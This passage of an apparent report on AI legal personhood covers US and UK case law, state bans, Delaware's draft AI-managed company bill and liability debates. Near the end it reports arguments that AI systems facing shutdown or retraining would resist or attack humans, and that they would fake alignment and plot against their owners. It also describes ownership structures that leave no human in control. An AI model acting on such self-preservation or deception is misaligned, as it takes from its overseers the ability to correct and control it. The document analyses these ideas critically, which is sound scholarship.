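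The result is different if 12 people deployed all 100 agents. A person with nine wallets counts as one member, so the group would have at most 12 members and would need at least 88 more. It might still be an ordinary unincorporated association, but without the protection of the DUNA act. If the agents started selling the repaired software and sharing the profits among their users, a court might decide that the 12 people were partners.

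A founder could try to get around the 100-member requirement by forming 100 LLCs and giving each one an agent. Companies are persons, so on paper the association would have 100 members. A judge might treat this as a sham if one founder owned all the companies and they had no other business. Even if the judge accepted it, the members would be the companies, not the agents, and each company would either have an owner or depend on the disputed argument for memberless LLCs.

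The group could operate for years before anybody checked its membership, because blockchain wallets do not show whether their owners are human and no official has to count a DUNA's members before it starts work. A creditor is most likely to do the counting. If the group owed a repair contractor $40,000 and its wallets held only $5,000, the contractor could argue that the association had never existed and try to collect the remaining $35,000 from the 12 people who deployed the agents.

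## Court rulings and statutes on machines as persons

An AI system could also try to claim rights in its own name rather than through a company or an association. No US or British court appears to have accepted such a claim, but few have had to consider one. In the best-known cases, a human asked for rights in work that a machine had supposedly done alone. Lawsuits brought in the names of animals are a closer comparison, because the animal was the claimant.

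### Stephen Thaler's patents and picture

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS and said it had designed a food container and a flashing emergency light without human help. From 2018, he applied for patents in several countries, naming DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner.

The US applications failed because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" who invents something, and the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, held in 2022 that this means a human being. The judges relied partly on a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court had read the word the same way in a statute on torture. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023.

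The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023. The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the judges took this to mean a human being. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a tree usually owns its fruit. The judges replied that this rule covers physical things, not inventions. They added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

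Results in other countries varied for a while. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, partly because the Australian statute does not define "inventor", but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS, but its patent office does not examine whether an application meets the legal requirements for an invention. The grant is therefore about as weak as an accepted company filing as evidence of a machine's legal status.

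Thaler's copyright case was about a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that his application listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register it. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal, though the law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the Copyright Act does not define "author".

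The judges worked out the meaning of "author" from the rest of the act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, an author's widow or widower can inherit some of the rights, and a transfer needs a signature. These rules make little sense for a machine. Thaler replied that companies can be authors too, since an employer owns the copyright in what its staff produce. But the act says only that the employer "is considered the author", and the judges took this to mean that a company can have an author's rights without having created the work.

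The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *The Final Word?*). It gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal ended the case but did not make the lower court's reading binding across the country.

These decisions do not settle whether a machine could be a legal person. A company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor under US law, so giving an AI system all of a company's rights would not have changed the outcome of the patent case. Even if Thaler had won, the patents would have named DABUS as the inventor, but Thaler would have owned them.

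Rulings that only a human can be an inventor affect businesses run by software. If the agent at Ruth's storage company, Larder, independently devised a better way to compress files, Larder could not patent the method in the United States, because it would have no human inventor. Larder could still keep the method secret and sell storage that uses it.

### Lawsuits in the names of animals

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises to challenge the US Navy's use of a powerful sonar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered separately whether the Constitution allows an animal to bring a case and whether Congress had authorized animals to sue under the environmental statutes involved.

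The judges saw nothing in the Constitution that would stop Congress from letting an animal sue, since it already lets companies and even ships do so. But they held that Congress had not done this. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, and its definition of a person does not mention animals. If Congress and the President had wanted to take such an extraordinary step, the judges wrote, "they could, and should, have said so plainly."

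That ruling weakens an argument for treating software as a company manager. The Endangered Species Act's list of persons includes "any other private entity", much as Delaware's list ends with "any other individual or entity", but the whales did not qualify as persons. A Delaware judge would not have to follow a federal ruling on a different statute, but the same reasoning easily applies to an AI agent.

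The Ninth Circuit returned to the question in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, had taken photographs of himself with the photographer David Slater's camera. The campaign group PETA sued Slater on the monkey's behalf for copyright infringement. The judges had doubts about the whale case, but it bound them. They accepted that Naruto had constitutional standing because the complaint said he was the author and owner of the pictures and had lost money. His case failed because the Copyright Act does not expressly let animals sue.

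The judges also held that PETA could not act as Naruto's "next friend", someone who sues for a person unable to do so, because it had no significant relationship with him. An AI system might meet this requirement more easily if its developer were willing to sue on its behalf. But the developer would often have interests of its own, such as avoiding liability for what the system had done.

Suppose a hosting firm wrongly deletes the files of Larder's agent, and the agent sues. Even under the generous reading in the whale case, the agent would need an injury of its own. Deafness would be a whale's own injury, but the deleted files and any lost income belong to Larder, which can sue for both without a court having to decide whether the agent is a person. The agent would also need a statute that gave it a right, and Congress has not passed one.

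### The chatbot that Air Canada blamed

Businesses may have an incentive to argue that software is a separate person, since they could then shift blame to it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be such an argument from the airline.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

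Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

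The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada may not have meant to claim as much as Rivers thought. But the argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because an employer is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work.

### State laws that deny AI personhood

At least four states have enacted laws against AI personhood, and legislators in several others have tried to do the same.

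| State | What it would forbid | Key wording or effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Personhood | The general definition of a person excludes AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Personhood | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court |
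| Tennessee | Personhood | "Person" excludes AI, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Personhood | AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate |
| Washington and South Carolina | Personhood | Copies Utah's list | Not enacted by June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Personhood, and AI as a shield from criminal liability | AI cannot be considered a person | Proposed in September 2026 |
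| Ohio | Personhood, ownership and management | AI cannot be an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri | Personhood, ownership and management | Nearly the same as Ohio's | Died in 2026 |

Idaho's law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It protects companies and other entities that Idaho law recognized as legal persons before 1 July 2022. This is most sensibly read as protecting kinds of entity, so an ordinary LLC formed after that date would still be a legal person. It is less clear how an Idaho court would treat a new kind of entity, such as the AI-managed company that Delaware has proposed.

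Utah's law is the most thorough of the four. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts as well as the legislature from giving legal personhood to AI, rivers, plants, weather or astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or "a person other than an individual", so a Utah judge cannot avoid the ban by giving an AI system only the kind of rights a company has.

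The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal rights group, has challenged the law under Utah's constitution. It mainly argues that judges decide who has rights under judge-made law, and that the legislature cannot dictate the answer. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no standing to sue and that the matter was a political question. According to Davis's *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the group is not asking the court to decide whether any nonhuman has rights. If the group won, Utah's judges could again consider a claim by an AI system, but they would not have to accept it.

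The case was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article objects that laws like these close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date. This overstates the problem, since a later legislature can repeal them, though nothing requires one to review them.

The original bill for Tennessee's law also defined "life" and "human being", and it counted embryos from fertilization as human beings. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate cut both definitions and kept only the exclusion of machines from the word "person". The House then passed the bill by 93 votes to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

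The sponsors of Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849* (2025) had companies in mind. In a press release, Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they cited AI systems that businesses had appointed as chief executives. But Michele Reneau, the House sponsor, wrote in *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons* that the bill "does not change corporate law". That seems right, since the bill's definition of a person included companies and excluded machines, and Tennessee still has its statute that lets blockchain programs manage some LLCs.

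Oklahoma's House approved the state's bill by 94 votes to 2, but it went no further. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported. He told HPPR that he would look at bringing back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The Washington and South Carolina legislatures had finished their regular sessions by June, so their bills would probably have to start again too.

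Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Her main concern is crime, and the aim is to stop people from escaping responsibility for criminal conduct because they used AI to carry it out, according to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026).

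### Bills against AI owners and managers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further than any of the enacted laws. It would bar AI systems from being legal persons, serving as officers, directors or managers, owning property, or marrying. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The tribunal in Moffatt's case refused to blame the machine without needing such a statute, although it held a company responsible rather than a human.

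The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, last saved in April, showed the bill still in its first committee. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it before then.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* used almost the same words. The House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records that a committee approved a revised version 10 to 0 and that nobody spoke against it at the hearing. Ungovr, which tracks AI legislation, lists it as having died when the session ended. Government Technology reports that state senator Joe Nicola had added similar language to a wider AI bill. The Senate passed a version of that bill on 6 May, but FastDemocracy records that a House committee voted against it six days later.

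### Ruth's company under each kind of law

Suppose Ruth is still Larder's only member, and the operating agreement commits the company to follow the agent's decisions on prices, suppliers and payments but does not call the agent a manager. Assume too that Larder was formed in whichever state's law is being considered.

A ban on AI personhood does not affect Larder, which is a legal person because it is an LLC. A Utah judge who lets Larder sue a customer recognizes the personhood of a company, which the statute does not forbid, and the agent needs no rights of its own for Larder to sue. The ban does stop Ruth from making the agent a member or manager of Larder, but LLC statutes probably stop her already.

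The same is true if Ruth leaves and Larder has no members. If the LLC statute allowed the company to continue, it would still be an entity separate from the program, even though an opponent could argue that a company without members is just the software under another name.

A ban on AI ownership changes little more. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from being legal entities "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. The word "controlling" does not cover the agent's practical control of Larder's bank account, because the clause only denies the agent a legal capacity. A company may still let software make its payments.

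The bill would also attribute assets that an AI system manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". For Larder's takings, that person is most naturally Larder, which operates the agent and already owns the money. But the wording is careless, because the underlying model's developer and the business using it are usually different companies. Read literally, the bill could give an AI laboratory a claim to the takings of every shop that uses its software, which surely nobody intended.

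Of the three, only the ban on AI managers might apply to Ruth's company. Leaving the word "manager" out of the agreement may not be enough, because the Ohio bill also forbids an AI system to "serve" in a "similar role". An agent that sets every price and chooses every supplier is doing what a manager does. Ruth would answer that the agent holds no position in the company and is only a tool she has chosen to rely on. That answer becomes weaker the more firmly the agreement binds Larder to the agent's decisions.

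If Ruth lost, Larder would survive, because the bill voids the "purported appointment" but doesn't dissolve the company. Management would presumably return to Ruth as the only member, and she could keep using the agent as long as she made the decisions herself, or at least approved them. If Larder had no members, it would be in much more trouble, because nobody would be left to take over.

Ruth could avoid the Ohio bill's ban by forming Larder in Delaware. Although the bill covers roles in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" without limiting this to Ohio companies, an Ohio court would normally apply Delaware law under the internal affairs rule, unless the legislature made clear that it wanted to override the rule.

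### Wording that would reach the company

To cover Larder reliably, a statute has to regulate the company's decisions, not the software's legal status. The strictest version would bar an LLC from treating an AI system's decision as its own unless a human has approved it. Ruth's agreement breaks that rule, but so does an airline that lets software set its fares or a bank that automatically blocks suspicious card payments. A legislature would therefore probably have to limit the rule to certain decisions, such as borrowing money or signing contracts above a set value.

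A more moderate rule would require every LLC to have at least one human with the legal authority and practical means to overrule its software. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) includes "natural-person control" among its recommendations on AI and legal personhood. Ruth would pass this test if she has the server password, since she can rewrite the agreement whenever she likes. A company with no members would fail, as would one with 1,000 members who can never gather enough votes to act. The rule would need to mention the power to overrule. If it required only a human manager, two software-controlled companies could outvote that person, as they can on a British board.

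Ohio's bill contains a weaker form of this idea. It requires the "owner" of an AI system to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" if the system could affect people's welfare or property. But the bill's definition of an owner includes companies, and the clause doesn't require the overseer to be human. A memberless Larder could claim to oversee its agent with a second agent.

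## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Delaware officials want to test a type of company managed by an AI agent, which Ohio's bill would prohibit. They have drafted a bill to create this entity, called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would still need an owner, and a state committee would decide who could form one.

### From an essay in *Science* to a draft bill

In 2023, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Norm Ai published the essay *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* in *Science*. As Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez summarize it, the essay found no clear legal bar in several states to a company run entirely by software. Bayern had been making a similar argument since 2014.

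Delaware took its first formal step in July 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution on an AI "sandbox", a program in which companies test a product under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. According to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), the state's AI Commission was to draft a bill by January 2026. The announcement mentioned healthcare, biotechnology, chemicals and finance as well as corporate governance.

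The draft, dated 2 June 2026, covers only businesses that an AI agent runs through an AIC. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to Spotlight Delaware. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

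Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the AIC in *Fortune* in July. They argued that a ban on AI agents doing business would probably fail. They expect this activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if the United States has no supervised option.

### One AI manager and one owner

Under Delaware's current LLC law, an AI agent probably can't be a manager because it isn't a "person". The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would make the term "person" include an AI agent "when used with respect to the manager". The agent could then manage the company and make contracts for it, but it could not own the company or anything the company holds. The title of The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) overstates the change, because the new legal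 identity would belong to the company.

An AIC must have exactly one member, which can be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but not another AIC. During the sandbox, however, only Delaware entities may apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so Ruth could not own an AIC directly. She could form an ordinary LLC to own one.

The member has more to do than an absentee shareholder. It chooses the agent and can change it. If the agent fails permanently, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business itself in the meantime. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. It binds the company even if nobody has signed it for the company, which avoids the problem Ruth's agreement might have in New York. The public certificate must name the member, which an ordinary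 Delaware LLC's certificate does not have to do.

If an AIC has no member, it dissolves. The draft omits the 90-day period in which an ordinary Delaware LLC can be rescued, and the operating agreement cannot change the rule. A member automatically loses its membership if it goes bankrupt or dissolves. The rule ensures that every AIC has an owner, but it has a serious drawback. A profitable AIC would have to close if its owner went bankrupt, even if the AIC could pay all its debts.

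### Lawsuits, knowledge and intent

An AIC could sue and be sued in its own name, but only its member, the owner, could start a lawsuit for it. If a supplier took an AIC's money and delivered nothing, the agent could collect the evidence, but the owner would have to decide whether to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", which seems to conflict with this part of the draft.

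The company's registered agent must forward court papers to both the company and a human representative whom the member has chosen. The registered agent must already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, and must have a Delaware office where a responsible individual is generally present during business hours. This would prevent somebody from setting up a registered agent just to serve a few AICs. If a claimant can't reach the registered agent, they can serve the papers on the Secretary of State.

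Some claims, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove when the defendant acted through software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. Suppose an agent tells a customer that it keeps three copies of her files, when its records show only one. She would not have to prove that the agent checked the records before it answered.

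The presumption about knowledge may be too broad. A large language model has learned from so much text that it could probably derive a vast number of facts that have never come up in its work. The company could presumably try to rebut the presumption, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Neither presumption extends to the member, so a customer who wants to hold the owner responsible for fraud would still need evidence about the owner.

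### Minimum capital and the owner's liability

The member must put in enough cash, or investments that it can quickly turn into cash, to make the company "adequately capitalized". To qualify, the company must:

- be able to continue in business
- have sufficient capital for the kind of business it does
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due
- have assets worth more than its liabilities, including possible future ones, plus a minimum amount
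- hold at least that minimum amount in cash or its near equivalent.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum. The draft gives no figure, so nobody can yet tell whether the minimum would be a serious safeguard.

The member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce that duty. The member also can't take out profits if doing so would leave the company with too little capital.

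In return, the company alone owes its debts. A claimant also can't hold the member liable by arguing that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent, as long as the company was adequately capitalized at the time. This protection is valuable because an AI agent that follows one owner's instructions can look like that owner's tool.

Even with enough capital in the company, the member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's published statement of purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" covers somebody who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, and it isn't limited to crimes. The Next Web's description of a willful violation as "a deliberate crime" is therefore too narrow.

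### A storage contract the company cannot perform

Suppose Ruth owns Pantry LLC, and Pantry is the sole member of Larder AIC, a new version of her storage business. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000 (an invented figure). Pantry has contributed $300,000 in cash, and Larder has no debts.

Larder's agent signs a contract to store a film company's archive for a year, then finds it can't get enough disk space. The film company has to pay another supplier $500,000 more than Larder had agreed to charge. It sues Larder in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the only court the draft allows to hear the dispute. If the film company wins, it can collect Larder's $300,000, which leaves $200,000 unpaid.

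The film company would then invoke Pantry's duty to add capital. With a debt of $500,000 and a minimum of $100,000, Larder needs assets of more than $600,000 to be adequately capitalized. It had only $300,000 when the debt arose, so Pantry would have to add slightly more than another $300,000. If a court enforced this duty literally, the film company would be paid in full, and Pantry would in effect be guaranteeing Larder's debts.

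Pantry would object that this defeats the purpose of limited liability. The draft protects members from the company's debts even "by way of contribution", and Pantry could argue that a duty to keep Larder in business ends when Larder dissolves. The film company would answer that a more specific section makes members liable for the contributions the act requires and lets creditors enforce them. The film company seems to have the better argument on the wording, at least if the shortfall arose before Larder dissolved. But the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this result, because Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to take part. The drafters need to resolve the conflict before anybody relies on the bill.

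If Pantry won that argument, it would normally lose only the $300,000 it had put in. The result could be different if it had behaved badly:

- **It had taken out too much money.** If Pantry had withdrawn $250,000 before the agent signed, Larder would have had only $50,000 left. Pantry would have to repay about $50,000 if it knew the withdrawal broke the rules. It would also lose its protection against the argument that Larder was merely its instrument or agent, although the film company would still have to prove this.
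- **It had used Larder to deceive the customer.** Pantry would be liable if it knew there was no disk space and had the agent take the order anyway.
- **It had let Larder stray from its stated purpose.** If the certificate mentioned only digital storage, and Pantry saw the agent start a business shipping reels of film, Pantry would be liable for allowing it.

Ruth's own savings would still be fairly safe, because Pantry is an LLC and protects her as LLCs usually do. Someone with a claim against Pantry could recover from it only what it owns. The draft requires Pantry to show that it has enough capital when it applies to the sandbox, but sets no minimum that Pantry itself must maintain afterward.

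### The sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide who may form an AIC. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members. The Governor would appoint four, and the remaining three would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. Four legislators could attend but not vote. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, and a rejected applicant could not appeal.

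Applicants could ask for exemptions from any Delaware statute, regulation or licensing rule except criminal and consumer protection laws. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. Two people who worked on the proposal told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions companies would want. Banking is the only lawful business that the draft expressly rules out. When Zeberkiewicz was asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but he did not think a company would do that.

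Applicants must swear that they are technically and operationally able to shut down their agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials withdraw permission. They must also describe their emergency measures for stopping unauthorized activity. These requirements rule out the independence that Bayern's technique is meant to create, in which nobody inside the company can switch the software off. But an applicant's sworn statement could be wrong, and the draft doesn't require anybody to test the shutdown before the agent starts work.

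The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to think its owner was breaking the law or acting against public policy. The owner could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, but the draft rules out any further appeal. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

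The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24. If a customer's contract included duties that continued after the test ended, the owner would have to perform them or find somebody else to do so. For example, if Larder had promised a customer two years of storage and its test ended after one, Pantry would have to arrange the second year.

Before doing business with anyone, the AIC must disclose who owns it, when the test will end, how to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. This excludes individual customers, so Larder could store files for a small company but not for a freelance photographer who trades in her own name. The exclusion may be a drafting mistake, because the AIC must tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

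The records that companies give the Secretary of State or the committee would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. Officials could share them with other regulators, but a customer could not use that law to find out whether earlier customers had complained. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) calls this secrecy a major question about the plan. Applications may contain trade secrets, so some confidentiality is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why complaints should be secret too.

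### Whether a memberless LLC could own an AIC

An AIC can't operate without a member, but a founder might try to make a memberless LLC its owner. The draft doesn't address this, and apparently no published commentary does either, so the answer has to be inferred from the draft and Delaware's existing LLC law.

Suppose Pantry's operating agreement commits it to follow the agent's decisions, and Ruth resigns as Pantry's only member. Pantry would dissolve unless somebody replaced her within the time Delaware law allows. Ruth can't use a state with more favourable rules, because Pantry has to be a Delaware company. If Pantry dissolved, it would stop being Larder's member and Larder would dissolve too, so the plan would probably fail.

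Two companies that own each other would have a better chance. Ruth could form Cellar LLC, make each company the other's only member, and resign from both. Pantry would then always have a member and would still be the kind of Delaware company that may own an AIC. The ban on one AIC owning another would not apply, because Pantry and Cellar are ordinary LLCs. On the wording alone, an AIC could therefore have an owner that no human owns.

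The committee would be unlikely to approve this if it were disclosed. But Ruth could apply while she still owned Pantry and change its ownership later, because the draft restricts transfers of Larder but not of Pantry. Pantry would still need a human representative, but that person need not control it. If Pantry followed the agent's decisions, the agent could rewrite Larder's operating agreement, and it would decide whether to start a lawsuit and whether Pantry used its power to shut the agent down.

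The Secretary of State could probably end the test on public policy grounds once she discovered the change. The bill could prevent this by requiring that a named human control the member throughout the test and that the member report any change of control.

### Conflicts of interest and the congressional inquiry

Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, leads the public-private partnership that is working out how companies would take part in the scheme. The Next Web objects that the official who would run the sandbox and the founder of a firm helping to build it wrote the proposal together. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez disclosed both roles in their article. The draft doesn't require anybody to buy Norm Ai's products, but every AIC would have to keep detailed records, which could create demand for compliance software. The draft also has no rule requiring committee members with a financial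 interest to step aside, although Delaware's general ethics laws might require it.

The state has a financial interest too. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of entity could be "a huge benefit". The test would raise little, because each AIC would pay $1,000 a year and even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million.

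On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer for documents about the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica report, says he fears the AIC would help human owners escape responsibility for harm. He also suspects companies may be using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors.

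TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the liability shield is too generous and its supporters have not justified it well enough. The criticism is strongest where the draft protects an owner from the argument that the agent was the owner's tool. In other respects the AIC is stricter than existing law. Ruth can already let an agent run an ordinary LLC, put in as little money as she likes and keep her limited liability. An owner who doesn't need an exemption from state rules might therefore see little reason to accept an AIC's capital requirements and supervision.

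Comer's complaint about transparency is harder to answer because the draft would keep so much confidential. According to TechSpot, Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. Delaware does not appear to have published a fuller reply.

Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had told Spotlight Delaware in June that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need support from three-fifths of the members of each house.

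## Who pays when a company run by software does harm

The argument over Delaware's liability shield is part of an older dispute about whether the law should allow companies run by software at all. Supporters say that such a company gives victims someone to sue, and that owning property and making contracts could give AI systems a reason to obey the law. Opponents expect people and software to use these companies to cause harm that nobody pays for. Limited liability already has this effect to some extent in any company, because victims rather than owners bear the losses that the company can't pay.

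### A defendant with money

Suppose an AI agent with no company behind it loses a wedding photographer's archive. The photographer could try to sue the person who set the agent up, the firm that hosted it or the laboratory that built its model, and each might blame the others. Brensing argues that responsibility gets lost this way today. If Ruth's company, Larder, had sold the storage, the photographer could sue Larder for breach of contract and collect from the company's bank account.

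*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that personhood itself is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up to solve particular problems. For example, the law could make it easier to contract with AI systems by creating a "target" that a court can sanction.

Suing a defendant helps a victim only if the defendant has assets. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls this "an empty formality" if the car has no assets. An LLC with $500 in the bank has the same problem, and it can leave the victim worse off than if there were no company. Without Larder, the photographer might have won a claim against Ruth, who has savings. A wrapper therefore helps victims only if it holds more than they could have collected from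 the people behind it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that personhood depends on consequences for breaking the law, and that nobody can jail an AI system. Nobody can jail an ordinary company either, but a prosecutor can charge the people who run it. If a company has no owner and no human manager, there may be nobody for the prosecutor to charge, except perhaps its founder.

### Contract and property rights as a reason to cooperate

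In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving some future AI systems rights of their own. These systems would outperform humans at most valuable work and pursue long-term goals, some of which people won't share. Today such a system would be the property of the company that built it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it would have a reason to resist.

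Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. An attack means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
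|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI system attacks, the humans get 1 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. The humans should attack either way, and the same is true for the AI system, so both attack and each gets 1.

Threatening the AI system with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would work, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and anything the AI system gained from the right would be a loss to humans.

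One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. Humans might then supply computing power for an AI system's own projects in return for a cancer drug. Both sides gain from each deal, and they can keep trading as long as neither destroys the other. Suppose that without trade, each side gets 3 from peace and 5 from a surprise attack. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, each gets 7 from peace and has no reason to attack first.

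But Salib and Goldstein accept that, even with these numbers, conflict could still break out in many ways. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The argument also depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think humans could have it for longer than many people expect, because even an AI system that was better at every task might pay humans to do some of the work and spend its own time on more valuable tasks.

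*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, calling for AI systems to be protected from any interference they have not consented to. It argues that they will fake agreement with human values, and plot against their owners, as long as people deny them the rights those values imply. The proposal seems a poor trade for humans, who would give up the power to correct a system before they knew whether it was trustworthy. Contracts are less risky because they can start small, and either side can stop trading if the other doesn't deliver.

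A corporate wrapper fits awkwardly with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. If Ruth owns Larder, she can take out the profits whenever she likes, so the agent can't count on keeping anything it earns. If Larder had no members, the agent would have more secure control of the money, but no owner could stop it if it misbehaved. Their argument also has little bearing on present-day software without long-term goals of its own. An agent that sets storage prices as instructed doesn't need property to keep it peaceful.

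### LoPucki's case against algorithmic entities

LoPucki calls a company with no human controller an "algorithmic entity" and argues that such entities would have their biggest advantage in crime. Software has no body to arrest and cannot be deterred by the threat of death, and it can sacrifice one copy of itself while others keep running. It can also do business under the company's name without revealing that no human is in charge. One of LoPucki's examples is a program that matches customers with hired killers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

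A criminal program might not register a company, since it could take payment in cryptocurrency without one. It would need a company mainly to deal with banks, landlords and ordinary suppliers, and banks check who controls a company. LoPucki's argument is therefore more worrying when applied to a mostly lawful business that neglects some of its obligations, such as a storage company that skips its backups.

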